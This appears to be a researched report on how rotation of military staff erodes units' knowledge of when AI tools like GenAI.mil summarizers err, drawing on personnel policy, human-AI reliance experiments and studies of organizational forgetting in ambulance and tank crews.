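# Personnel rotation and the loss of unit knowledge about AI tools' failure patterns

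## Military rotation and the AI tools that staffs use

Armed forces rotate their people on a schedule, and a staff officer or sergeant typically holds a post for two or three years. When they leave, the unit loses whatever they learned on the job unless colleagues have picked it up. Since late 2025, a growing part of what American staffs learn is which AI outputs they can use as is and which they should check. No published study appears to have measured how much of this knowledge units lose through rotation. The case for concern rests on evidence from older automated weapons, research into how organizations forget, and experiments with people who use AI. The evidence on rotation itself is firmer because it comes from personnel rules, official counts and statements by defense officials.

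### An invented planning section

In an invented example, the twelve-member planning section of an army division uses a language-model tool to merge incoming reports into one summary of where friendly units are. A language-model tool is software built on a large language model that summarizes, answers questions or drafts plans for a staff. The tool usually works well. But in about 1 output in 200, when two reports disagree about a unit's position, it keeps the old location and drops the new one, and the summary doesn't show that the reports conflicted.

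Three of the twelve staff members know that the AI tool's summaries can misplace a unit when source reports disagree about its location. A captain discovered this when a summary put an engineer company on the wrong side of a river it had crossed six hours earlier, and told a major and a sergeant on the same shift. When reports disagree about a location, these three now open the originals and compare the times, while the other nine plan from the summary.

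The captain has found a *failure pattern*, a recurring kind of error that a tool makes under recognizable conditions. The conditions matter more than the error rate because staff can use them to decide which outputs to check. Suppose a tool gets 1 summary in 200 wrong. If errors were random, staff would have to check all 200 to catch it. But if errors occur only when the source reports disagree about a location, and 10 of the 200 summaries draw on such reports, someone who knows the pattern can catch the error by checking those 10. Without that knowledge, a person will probably check none of the summaries rather than all 200.

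Real tools have faults that could produce such patterns. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, warned in a review of AI decision support for commanders that these systems tend to fail in settings that differ from their training data. It also said that large language models can produce wrong information in a confident tone, with made-up justifications, and make users more willing to accept a bad recommendation. The confident tone is a particular problem for the nine, because it makes a bad summary read like a good one.

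*Reliance knowledge* is what users know about when to accept a tool's output, when to check it and how to check it. In the example, it includes knowledge of the tool's faults, the captain's confidence in the locations given by the other nineteen summaries in twenty, which saves hours, and the method of comparing times on the original reports. Some of it is *tacit knowledge*, which people use but have not written down and may find hard to put into words. The captain has not written down the rule about conflicting locations, but could do so in one sentence. The sergeant often suspects a summary before opening any source because a unit seems to have stood still too long for its task, but could not easily tell a newcomer how long is too long.

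### How people leave

*Rotation* is the planned movement of people between posts, or of units into and out of a deployment. *Turnover* is the share of its people that a unit replaces in a given period, for any reason. Reassignment is the most regular source of turnover. *Life in the Military*, a Today's Military page for prospective recruits, states that American service members typically get orders for a permanent change of station every two to three years, and sooner in some specialties. This is a lasting move to a new duty station, usually with family and furniture.

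The current rules date from May 2026. The first volume of *Military Personnel Assignments* (2026), from the Department of War (the name the Pentagon has used since a 2025 executive order), requires members posted in the continental United States to stay at a station for at least 36 months before moving. It lists 25 exceptions, including schooling, sea duty, an overseas tour and preparation for a unit's deployment. The services may also let an officer of colonel's rank waive the minimum for people with at least 24 months on station. The normal tour is also 36 months on the Joint Staff and at the combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in a region or for a function. By law, an officer may not spend more than 48 months on the Joint Staff, or return there permanently within two years of leaving, unless the secretary approves an exception.

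The second volume of the Department of War's *Military Personnel Assignments* (2026) sets the standard overseas tour at 36 months for people who bring their families and 24 months for those who come alone. People serving alone normally stay 12 months at posts that are remote or unsuitable for families. If everyone in the hypothetical twelve-person section served exactly 36 months, four would leave each year. With 24-month tours, six would leave each year, and with 12-month tours, all twelve would.

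Actual stays have often been shorter than 36 months, though the figures are old. *Military Personnel* (2001), by Congress's auditors at GAO, put the average time between moves at about two years, with about a third of all members moving each year. Military Times' *PCS costs rising across the force even as moves decline* (2015) cited Marine Corps data showing that, for moves within the continental United States, at least half of enlisted moves came at or before 32 months and at least half of officers' moves at or before 35. The Department of Defense's more recent *Permanent Change of Station (PCS) Targeted Reductions Review* (2025) counts 260,000 to 280,000 members moving each year, or about one in five of an active force of about 1.3 million. That is a lower rate than moves every two to three years would produce. Young enlisted people, who are few in a division's planning section, may explain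 part of the gap, since the rules allow most of those on a first contract of up to four years only one move after initial training.

When several qualified people could fill a vacancy in the continental United States, the services first consider the one with the longest time on station. This is fair to families, but it also means that the person considered first for a move is the one who has had the most chances to see the unit's AI tool fail.

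Deployment removes people in other ways. The whole section may go abroad for some months and then hand its work there to a relieving unit, or a few members may go to fill gaps in another unit. Units also take in many new members shortly before they leave. RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government, examined personnel records for 153 deployments of Army reserve-component units between 2003 and 2008. RAND's *Reserve Component Unit Instability* reports that 40 to 50 percent of the soldiers who deployed with the units studied in detail had been in the unit for less than a year. Some units held important training as much as a year before deployment, and RAND's *Army Reserve Units Have High Turnover Prior to Deployment* (2010) reports cases in which 30 to 50 percent of the soldiers due to deploy would have missed it. These were infantry battalions, military police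 companies and truck companies in the reserves, so the percentages do not apply to an active division's staff. Such a staff might still have the same problem, because people who arrive in September would have missed a January briefing on what the tool gets wrong.

Schooling also causes turnover, because many of the long career courses that officers and sergeants attend have required a move. The Army has started to change this. *Army reduces PCS moves to boost readiness and family stability* (Chipman, 2026) reports that more soldiers now study at a distance or attend on temporary duty and then return. It also reports that the Army avoided more than 5,000 school-related moves in fiscal 2025 by keeping people in place for two years around such courses. A planning section whose members attend on temporary duty loses them only for the length of the course, not permanently.

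Finally, people quit, retire or wash out. SOFREP's *The Army's Attrition Crisis* repeats a Military.com report, based on internal Army data, that nearly a quarter of soldiers recruited since 2022 did not complete their first contracts. The figure is second-hand, and it covers recruits, whose loss matters more to a gun crew than to a division staff.

### One at a time or all at once

The damage from a given amount of turnover can depend on its timing. In *staggered replacement*, people leave a unit a few at a time, so newcomers overlap with experienced members, while in *block replacement* a whole unit or crew changes at once.

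For most of the twentieth century the US Army moved individuals in and out of combat units, even during the wars in Korea and Vietnam. CSBA (2004), a defense think tank in Washington, traced the practice to a personnel system focused on giving each soldier a varied career. In 2004 the Army planned to form combat units that would stay intact for about three years. *The Effect of Personnel Stability on Organizational Performance* (2008), a dissertation published by RAND, dates the start of the change to 2003 and describes the assumption behind it, that stable membership produces cohesion, which in turn produces effectiveness.

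If the planning section staggers replacements on 36-month tours, someone leaves about every three months. The captain, the major and the sergeant would probably leave at different times. A newcomer would have eleven colleagues, up to three of whom know about the locations, but the subject might not come up. Departures would also cluster in the summer, because the services should, where practicable, time parents' moves to avoid disrupting the school year.

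Under block replacement, all twelve would keep and add to what they know for three years, then leave together. Their successors would learn about the tool either during the *handover*, when the outgoing holder of a post passes on duties and knowledge to the incoming one, or by repeating their predecessors' mistakes. An army that staggers its replacements at home can still face this problem abroad, whenever one deployed headquarters relieves another.

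### Fewer household moves

American policy now favors longer stays, for reasons that have little to do with AI. In May 2025 Jules Hurst, then performing the duties of under secretary for personnel, directed the military departments to plan cuts in spending on discretionary moves. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Permanent Change of Station Targeted Reductions Review and Personnel Policy Changes* (2025), sets the reductions at 10 percent in fiscal 2027, 30 percent in 2028, 40 percent in 2029 and 50 percent in 2030, measured against the fiscal 2026 budget and adjusted for inflation. Discretionary moves include those within the continental United States, to and from overseas posts, and for training. Hurst cited the burden on families, the disruption of units and a bill of about $5 billion a year. He also requested career paths that would let some people specialize and stay longer in a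 position.

The target is a sum of money, so a service can meet part of it by canceling its most expensive moves. Costs vary widely. According to GAO's *Military Compensation* (2015), moves to, from or between overseas posts averaged $13,336 between 2001 and 2014, the most of any category. A service could therefore halve the budget without halving the number of people who move.

So far only the Army has published numbers for its cuts to moves. In June 2026 it announced cuts of more than 12,000 moves in fiscal 2026 and more than 13,600 in fiscal 2027. Each figure equals about 5 percent of the moves all the services make in a year. Army Times reported in July that the Navy and the Marine Corps had set no such figures. *Here’s Where the Services Stand in Cutting PCS Moves*, an updated version of that report from MOAA, an association of military officers, adds the Air Force to the services without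 figures. A Marine Corps spokesman told Army Times that every move already meets a validated operational requirement, which does not suggest large cuts there.

Canceling a move doesn't necessarily keep someone in the same job. The Department of War counts time on station by location, even if a person serves in several units there. The U.S. Navy lets a sailor meet the 36-month minimum with one or more tours in the same area. So the captain might leave the planning section after 14 months to command a company on the same post. The captain's time on station would continue, but the section would lose the person who found the fault. The loss would be smaller than if the captain had gone to Korea, because former colleagues could still walk over and ask about the fault, if they knew there was something to ask about. Longer stays could even increase such job changes if the Army still wants officers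 with varied experience and has to provide it at one post. The official figures on moves don't show whether this happens, because they count changes of station rather than time in each job.

### What staffs use in late 2026

Most American military personnel who use language-model tools at work can now reach them through GenAI.mil, a platform that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 to service members, civilian employees and contractors. It started with Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that two more models were added on August 31, 2026, and described how a dispute over limits on military use had kept out a fourth, Anthropic's Claude. The Pentagon intends its version of ChatGPT for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Oliverio (2026) reported in *The military’s ChatGPT is now live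 via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* that users may give it controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret.

Use of generative AI has spread fast. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, said in September 2026 that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million people had used the platform and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). He put the number of generative AI users at the start of President Trump's second term at roughly 80,000. A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported that higher figure from another senior official. The platform's total users cannot be fewer than its users in a single week, so Mazol's figure may have been out of date. By either count, more than half the department has used the platform.

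Division staffs are among the users. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026), a trade-press article, reported that a Pentagon team was streamlining workflows at the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps. Unit positions in a real operation are normally secret, so the invented section could merge only exercise traffic and similar material on the unclassified platform. Mazol said that the department will extend the models to its secret and top-secret networks.

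Staffs also use Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence, sensor data and logistics records and speeds up targeting. Although it is not a chatbot, its users also need to know when its output is wrong. The system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). From October 1, the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorized personnel at every echelon of the commands covered (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). It also told those commands to name an implementation lead, who will presumably rotate too.

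The summer of 2026 was the first moving season after GenAI.mil opened, so people who left then took with them at most eight or nine months of practice on the platform, nearly all of it with Gemini. Those who arrived that summer and serve a full tour will leave in 2029 with three years of practice.

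## How a unit learns when its AI tool errs

The people who left in the summer of 2026 could take reliance knowledge with them only if they had acquired it. For a planning section to learn a failure pattern, the tool must first make the error in an output that someone uses. That person must then notice the error, link it to a condition such as conflicting reports, test the link on later outputs, and tell colleagues. Any of these steps can fail. No published study appears to have followed a military staff through these steps, so this section relies on arithmetic, experiments with students, online workers and doctors, and older research on small groups.

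The unit also needs its tool's errors to fall into recognizable kinds, and many do. In *DeepEdu-F* (2026), which describes AI agents for education in Vietnam, 115 of the 142 confirmed failures in a 500-task run resembled at least one later failure, even though the agent drew lessons from its mistakes during the run. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill each required and looked for skills on which a language model got at least a third of the problems wrong. GPT-3.5 Turbo had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6 percent of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2 percent. A better model may therefore leave users fewer patterns to learn, with a larger share of its errors outside them.

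### Meeting the error

If a tool gets a fraction *p* of its outputs wrong, the chance that *n* outputs are all correct is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that a user has encountered at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The tool in the invented planning section gets 1 summary in 200 wrong, so a user has a 95 percent chance of encountering an error after about 600 summaries, or 60 working days at ten a day.

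But users can miss an error. If they notice only 30 percent of such errors, *p* falls from 0.005 to 0.0015, and a user needs about 2,000 outputs, or 200 working days, for the same 95 percent chance of noticing one. Leave and holidays reduce a year to roughly 230 working days, so this is more than ten months of a two- to three-year posting. Half of users would notice their first error within about 46 working days.

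A user can seldom tell from one error what condition produces it, though. At ten outputs a day, and with 30 percent of errors noticed, a user needs about 4,200 outputs, or 420 working days, for a 95 percent chance of noticing three such errors. That takes about 22 months, so someone on a 24-month tour has two months left to use the knowledge. The table gives the working days needed for a 95 percent chance under the same assumptions.

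| Error rate | Meet one error | Notice one error | Notice three errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 15 | 50 | 105 |
| 1 in 200 | 60 | 200 | 420 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 | 2,100 |

A more accurate tool does less damage, but its users take longer to learn its faults. At 1 error in 1,000, they need over four years to notice one, which is longer than any standard tour.

These figures assume errors arrive independently and at a steady rate, which they probably don't. During a large exercise, with many units moving and reporting late, reports might conflict every hour, and a planner could learn the pattern in a week. In a quiet month on post, there might be no conflicts. Two people with equal time in the job could therefore know very different amounts about the tool.

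### Noticing it

A study of doctors by Biro and colleagues (2025) suggests that 30 percent is a realistic noticing rate. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, 20 primary care physicians each handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and four of the drafts contained errors. Epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 did not deal with the errors adequately, so only 25 to 35 percent did. These physicians had trained in the subjects involved, and more than one draft in five contained an error. A planner who sees an error in one output in 200 has less reason to keep looking and might well notice a smaller share.

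Supervisors can't easily spot the tool's failures for users. *MonitrLLM* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, describes a conversation that looked productive and that the user had rated well. Only the user's note on the outcome showed that it had failed. Follow-up prompts were the one rough signal of failure in the transcripts. Users reported failure in 30 percent of conversations with follow-up prompts and in 12 percent of those without.

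To learn when an AI tool errs, users mostly need to find out the right answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave students this feedback in the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* The 123 students answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an assistant built on GPT-4.5, a model OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, it argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never, depending on the group, and the students saw the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, it always disagreed with the student. It persuaded 95 percent of the students for whom it had always been right and 61 percent of those for whom it had always been wrong.

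The second experiment, with 128 students, was the same except that nobody saw the correct answers. This time the assistant persuaded 90 percent of the students for whom it had always been right and 89 percent of those for whom it had been wrong four times in a row. In a survey afterwards, students did rate the assistant that was always wrong as making more errors than the one that was always right, so they seem to have had some suspicion of it but not to have acted on it.

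Because these experiments took place at different times, Jones and colleagues ran a third with 420 students and randomly assigned who saw correct answers. This time, the last question was one the student had already answered correctly and with great confidence, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. Some students got only a one-line hint from the assistant, while others had a conversation with it. Among those who had a conversation and had seen correct answers, the assistant talked 67 percent out of the right answer if its record was perfect and 21 percent if it had always been wrong. Among those who had not seen correct answers, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

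A summarizing tool isn't designed to persuade anyone, and five conversations are few. In other ways the students had an easier task than a staff would, because the bad assistant was wrong every time and the correct answer, when they got it, came immediately. The captain in the invented section learned of the error because the engineer company's true position became known. Often a different shift will learn the truth, or it will arrive after the plan has changed for other reasons. Exercises are an exception, since the people running them know where every unit is and could tell the staff which summaries were wrong.

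Knowing the subject also helps people catch an AI tool's errors. In the first two experiments, students felt sure of their answers to the first question, which came before the assistant had any track record. Among those who disagreed with the assistant on that question, it persuaded 84 percent when its answer was true and 57 percent when its answer was false. On the final question, where students felt unsure, true answers were no more persuasive than false ones. A planner who has driven the roads in an area is more likely to catch a misplaced unit there than one who arrived last week.

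### Linking it to a condition

An AI's *error boundary* separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) reported early experiments on how people learn this boundary, which used a simple game and no language model. In each version of the game, 25 online workers decided which objects on an assembly line were defective. They could accept an AI's recommendation or press a button that did the job correctly but earned nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. The workers got feedback after every round, and on average their choices improved.

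One worker's record shows how uneven the learning can be. The AI was wrong about every small circle. The worker first learned to distrust its verdict on small red circles but kept accepting it on small blue ones. After several losses, the worker began to distrust the AI on blue ones, then wrongly accepted its verdict on a red one. The worker took about 45 rounds to work out that color was irrelevant, even though there were only three visible features, the AI's error was consistent, and feedback was immediate.

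Workers scored lower when the condition had two alternatives (red squares or small circles, for instance) and generally when objects had more features. They also struggled when the condition predicted the AI's errors less reliably. If the AI was wrong in 70 or 85 percent of the cases that met the condition and never in the others, workers improved over time, though more slowly when the errors were less regular. If it was wrong in 85 percent of the cases that met the condition and 15 percent of the rest, the share of workers who chose correctly stayed near half throughout.

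The planning section's problem is harder than any of these in one respect. Its tool is wrong only when reports conflict, and even then only about one time in ten, so most cases of conflicting reports would seem to show that the tool handles them well.

Newer studies use generative tools or machine translation, but few look at error patterns, and the abstract of *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026) notes that little earlier research has compared the effects of different patterns. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), Han, Balepur and colleagues gave 45 people 16 French passages with machine translations. For each sentence, participants could accept the translation or give up points for a professional one, and a program then tried to answer a question from the resulting text. Participants got better at picking out the sentences that mattered,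 except for the 13 with only basic French, who instead requested more and more professional translations. Visible faults such as incomplete sentences were the easiest to learn from. Topic was the hardest, although the machine translator did worse on sport than on science.

The language groups were small, so the differences between them are tentative. But the result is discouraging for the planning section, because the summary still reads smoothly when the tool drops a new location, and the condition that explains the error is in the source reports, which a hurried reader doesn't check.

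People may also respond more to how many errors a tool makes than to which tasks it gets wrong. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids did not differ significantly between participants who saw failures on simple diagrams (23 cents) and those who saw them on complex ones (25 cents). These averages don't show whether people bid less for the kind of diagram the tool had failed on, which is what staff would need to learn to do.

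Someone who does find the condition can act to remove it, as well as check outputs. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), a review of a research program on explainable AI, describes a game in which researchers had planted faults in the AI that fought for the player. One version stopped attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom-left quadrant and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this could use their own units to draw enemies out of that quadrant. Similarly, a planner who knows about conflicting reports can radio the unit to confirm its position before running the summary.

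### Testing the link, and false rules

A single error fits many explanations. The summary that misplaced the engineer company drew on conflicting reports, but suppose it was also long, produced at night, about engineers and about a river crossing. Suppose these last four features are coincidences and each appears in half of all summaries. A second error would rule out two of them on average, and a third would rule out one more. If the unit notices 30 percent of errors, it finds one every 67 working days on average. After two more errors, or about 133 working days, the captain would still have about one false explanation alongside the true one, conflicting reports.

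Deliberate checking is faster, but it can mislead. The captain might decide to open the originals whenever reports conflict, which happens in 1 summary in 20, or once every two working days. Even if the rule is right, there is a 35 percent chance that ten checks, a month's worth, will turn up no error, and the captain might then drop the rule. To have a 95 percent chance of catching another error, the captain would need 29 checks, which would take about 58 working days.

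These checks also can't show whether the tool is reliable when reports agree. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 of those other summaries are wrong, the captain would have to check about 300 and find no errors. A staff is unlikely to spare the time, so it will probably write a rule based on the errors it has found and assume the tool is reliable elsewhere.

People also carry their impressions of a tool from one kind of work to another. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people work with a simulated assistant on three tasks of ten items each. The assistant was right on 30 percent of the grammar items, 60 percent of the travel plans and 90 percent of the questions about pictures, and participants saw the correct answer every time. Participants whose estimate of the assistant's accuracy was 10 points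 higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher, although the tasks were unrelated. Someone who finds that a tool writes good memos may therefore expect it to get locations right, and someone who sees it make a grammatical mistake may stop using it for logistics.

Within each task, participants changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as they would have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. This gives some protection against overreacting to one bad answer, but it also means a wrong first impression takes longer to correct.

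A wrong answer may change people's expectations of an AI tool more often than a right one. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) trained a program on people's judgments to predict how often seeing a model's answer to one question would change someone's view of how it would do on another. The average prediction was 46 percent after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one. One bad summary about a bridge could therefore lead a unit to make a rule against using the tool for anything to do with bridges.

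A rule like that is hard to correct because people who avoid a use get no further evidence about it. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes this problem in economic terms. Workers who keep to the uses they consider safe may never discover that the tool does well elsewhere, or that it has improved there. Misplaced trust, by contrast, keeps producing errors that somebody might notice. The argument is theoretical, and it is unknown how many such rules real staffs follow.

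A true rule can also become false when the developer changes the tool. Bansal and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which a more accurate version of an AI hurt the performance of people working with it because it made new errors in cases where they had learned to trust the old version. After an update like that, a unit has to redo part of its learning.

### Telling the others

Twelve people encounter errors much faster than one. If every member of the planning section reads ten different summaries a day, and each notices 30 percent of the errors, the section has a 95 percent chance of noticing one error within 17 working days and three within 35. But about three times in four, three different people will have noticed those three errors. Each will have seen one odd result, corrected it and gone back to work. They have enough evidence to suspect a pattern only if they compare notes, and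 a single bad summary may not seem worth mentioning.

The psychologist Daniel Wegner was the first to analyze *transactive memory*, a group's shared sense of which member knows what. In a couple, for example, if one partner remembers the birthdays and the other the bills, each needs to remember only whom to ask. Smith applied the idea to US Air Force crews in *The Effect of Transactive Memory and Collective Efficacy on Aircrew Performance*.

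In the classic experiment, reported in *Group Versus Individual Training and Group-Performance* (Liang, Moreland and Argote, 1995), people learned to assemble transistor radios, some in groups and others alone. A week later, everyone worked in groups of three to recall the procedure and then build a radio. Those who had learned in a group stayed with the same people, while those who had learned alone joined new groups. The groups that had trained together remembered more and built better radios.

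People who had trained together also knew each other better, which could have helped in other ways. The researchers therefore studied videotapes for signs of transactive memory, such as members remembering different parts of the job, working together smoothly and trusting each other's knowledge of radios. They concluded that it accounted for most of the benefit of group training. A review by Lewis and Herndon (2011) found that later laboratory and field studies consistently linked transactive memory to better group performance. It's unclear from the field studies which causes which, since groups that work well may also get to know each other's strengths as a result.

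Someone building a radio who forgets where a part goes knows they have forgotten, and asks. The nine members of the planning section who don't know about the locations have no reason to ask, because the bad summary looks complete. They may all know to ask the captain about the tool and still never ask about locations. Transactive memory helps them only if something first makes them doubt the summary, or if the captain tells them the rule without being asked.

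Even so, a unit often comes to depend on one member whom everyone asks. This person hears about everyone's odd results and can connect three sightings that would have meant little to the people who made them. This saves the other eleven a good deal of effort, but they don't learn the answers themselves, so it works only while that person is there. And if the captain blames night shifts for errors that conflicting reports actually cause, the whole section will probably do the same, since hardly anyone else has seen enough errors to disagree.

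## How much knowledge leaves with the people

The captain, the major and the sergeant in the invented planning section will probably all leave within three years. The section's loss depends on what kind of knowledge they had and who else has it. Nobody appears to have measured this loss for AI tools. Measuring it would mean planting known errors in a tool's output and counting how many a unit catches before and after its people change. The closest measurements come from ambulance crews. Studies of tank crews, production lines and simulated organizations help show when turnover does harm.

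### Ambulance crews in Mississippi

Researchers who study how organizations forget usually estimate a *retention rate*, the fraction of past experience that still improves performance one period later. If a firm has done 100 jobs and its retention rate is 0.7 per quarter, three months later those jobs help it as much as 70 recent ones would. Most of these researchers had only totals for each firm, so they had to weight the experience of people who had left the same as that of people who had stayed.

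David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, had records that identified each paramedic, so they could separate the two. In their model, a firm's useful experience at the end of a quarter is

*E* = λ*S* + *s* + γ*L* + μ*n*

Here *S* is the past experience of people who stayed and *L* that of people who left. Stayers gain new experience *s* this quarter, and newcomers gain *n*. Each quarter, stayers' past experience keeps a fraction λ of its value, and leavers' keeps a fraction γ. If γ is lower than λ, the firm loses more experience when a person leaves than that person would have forgotten by staying. If μ is below 1, a newcomer's work this quarter adds less to the firm's experience than the same amount of work by a stayer.

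David and Brachet estimated these numbers from 139,651 ambulance runs to injured people in Mississippi between 2001 and 2005, and used records back to 1991 to count each paramedic's earlier runs. They measured performance by the time from the alert to the patient's arrival at a hospital, which averaged 36 minutes. Dispatchers send an ambulance because it is close and available, so experienced paramedics can't choose easier patients. The estimates also adjust for the type of injury, the hour and the area, among other factors.

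David and Brachet estimate that a firm keeps about 77 percent of a paramedic's past experience a quarter later if the paramedic stays (λ) and about 37 percent if the paramedic leaves (γ). For a paramedic with 100 past runs, the firm loses the equivalent of 23 runs in any case and another 40 if the paramedic leaves. After allowing for the replacement's own work, David and Brachet attribute some 62 percent of the forgetting to turnover when the firm replaces an average paramedic with a beginner.

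The estimate of μ, 1.34 with a standard error of 1.67, is too imprecise to be of much use. Its 95 percent range runs from below zero to about 4.6, so a newcomer's runs could be worth less than a veteran's, the same or more. This also makes the 62 percent share less certain. It would be 64 percent if μ were 1, but under 30 percent if μ were at the top of its range.

As an illustration, the table shows the percentage of the planning section's past experience with its AI tool that would still count if the same rates applied, all twelve members had equal experience, and everyone who left did so at the start of the year.

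| Time since the departures | Nobody leaves | Four of twelve leave | All twelve leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 77 | 64 | 37 |
| 6 months | 59 | 44 | 14 |
| 9 months | 46 | 32 | 5 |
| 12 months | 35 | 24 | 2 |

When four people leave, the section ends the year with 24 percent of its knowledge instead of 35, so most of the loss comes from forgetting by people who are still there. Block replacement leaves it with almost none. These results change little within the statistical margins, which after a year are 27 to 46 percent for people who stay and 0.3 to 7 percent for people who leave.

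Ambulance speed is only a rough proxy for knowledge of when to rely on an AI tool. David and Brachet attribute the faster times to better routes, quicker diagnosis and practiced technique, which improve a little with each run. The gains are also small, since a paramedic with 50 percent more experience took about 40 seconds off a 36-minute run. By contrast, a colleague can learn the captain's whole rule about conflicting reports in one sentence and use it the same day.

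Speed may also fade faster than reliance knowledge. David and Brachet cite earlier research in which people lost speed sooner than accuracy, so a planner might remember to check conflicting reports long after a paramedic would have slowed down. Reliance knowledge also often makes people slower, because they know when to stop and open the original reports, so a section that had lost it might well produce its summaries faster.

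The ambulance figures probably apply better to the sergeant's knowledge than to the captain's, because people learn to sense when a unit has stood still too long by seeing many cases. For the captain's rule, the number of people who know it matters more.

### Counting the people who know

Three of the section's twelve members know the rule about conflicting reports. If four members leave at random, there are 495 possible groups of four, and nine of them include all three people who know the rule. The chance of losing all three is therefore 1.8 percent. The table gives the chance that everyone who knows the pattern leaves, for different numbers of people who know it.

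| People who know | Four leave | Six leave | All twelve leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 33% | 50% | 100% |
| Two | 9.1% | 23% | 100% |
| Three | 1.8% | 9.1% | 100% |

Four departures a year correspond to 36-month tours and six to 24-month tours. If only the captain knows the rule, the chance of losing it in a year with four departures is 33 percent. Telling one colleague cuts that to 9 percent. Under block replacement, everyone leaves at once, so telling colleagues doesn't help unless one of them tells the successors.

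These chances cover a single year. If four people left at random every year and nobody passed the rule on, the chance that all three people who know it would be gone is 14 percent after two years and 32 percent after three. With fixed 36-month tours, everyone now in the section would be gone after three years, including those three. Staggered replacement gives a unit more time to pass on what it knows, but the knowledge is still lost if nobody does.

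The longest-serving members are usually the next to go, so real departures aren't random either. Suppose the three who know are all among the six longest-serving members, and the four longest-serving leave this year. The chance that all three leave is 20 percent, eleven times the figure for random departures, and it rises to 100 percent if all six leave.

A unit can also lose the use of a rule that someone still knows. With four random departures, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one of the three leaves in the first year. If the captain and the major go, the sergeant still knows about the locations but works only one shift, and nobody checks them on the other shifts.

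### Tank crews with new members

The US Army worried about turnover in tank crews in the 1970s, and its researchers tested the effects directly. A crew of the time had a commander, a gunner, a loader and a driver. Eaton and Neff (1978), in *The Effects of Tank Crew Turbulence on Tank Gunnery Performance*, worked with a battalion at Fort Carson that had just finished its annual gunnery test. They formed 44 crews, had them take a similar test again, and analyzed the 40 that completed it:

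- Eleven intact crews kept their members and their jobs.
- Ten reshuffled crews had people in their usual jobs but with unfamiliar crewmates.
- Nine crews had unfamiliar crewmates and people in new jobs, with gunners acting as commanders and loaders acting as gunners.
- Ten crews had experienced commanders and drivers, but their gunners and loaders were cooks, military policemen, radio operators and others from outside the tank force, who had had three days of training.

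The reshuffled crews did about as well as the intact ones, with no significant difference on any of the twelve measures. The crews with people in new jobs did much worse than the intact crews. They scored significantly fewer points and were slower to open fire, and the gap was widest at night. These figures probably understate the harm, because they exclude two crews with people in new jobs that did not finish, one of which was disqualified for a gross safety violation. The crews with cooks and military policemen did not differ significantly from the intact crews.

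The loaders who became gunners had spent the gunnery season in a tank with a gunner. They had also taken classroom lessons in other crew members' jobs, but had little practice. Working next to someone who knew the job had evidently not taught them to do it. Similarly, the nine members of the planning section who don't know about the locations have worked beside the captain for months and still plan from the summary.

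The three-day course is more encouraging, since it brought complete outsiders up to the standard of trained crewmen on this test. But its designers knew what the test would require and left out maintenance and tactics, and the outsiders served with experienced commanders. A unit can give newcomers a short course on its AI tool only if somebody has already found the failure patterns and either is still there or has written them down.

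The results from the reshuffled crews don't show that familiar colleagues are unimportant. With about ten crews in each group, the experiment could detect only large differences. Members of the intact crews may also have been nearly as new to each other as those in the reshuffled ones. Eaton and Neff surveyed 211 crews in Germany and found that complete crews had typically been together for only one or two months. They also found no link between how long a whole crew had been together and its score. But commanders and gunners who had trained together for longer opened fire sooner, and gunners with more training hit more targets.

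A later Army study was larger than the experiment, but it only observed crews as they were. Kress (1981), in *Validation of Tank Gunnery Training Tasks*, followed the 54 crews of a battalion in Germany. In the nine weeks before their gunnery test, 109 of the 216 crew positions changed hands, and 47 of the crews had at least one change. Half the crews had been together for 1.2 months or less. Neither speed nor accuracy was related to how long a crew had been together or how long its commander and gunner had been paired. However, gunners who had held the job longer hit more of their targets.

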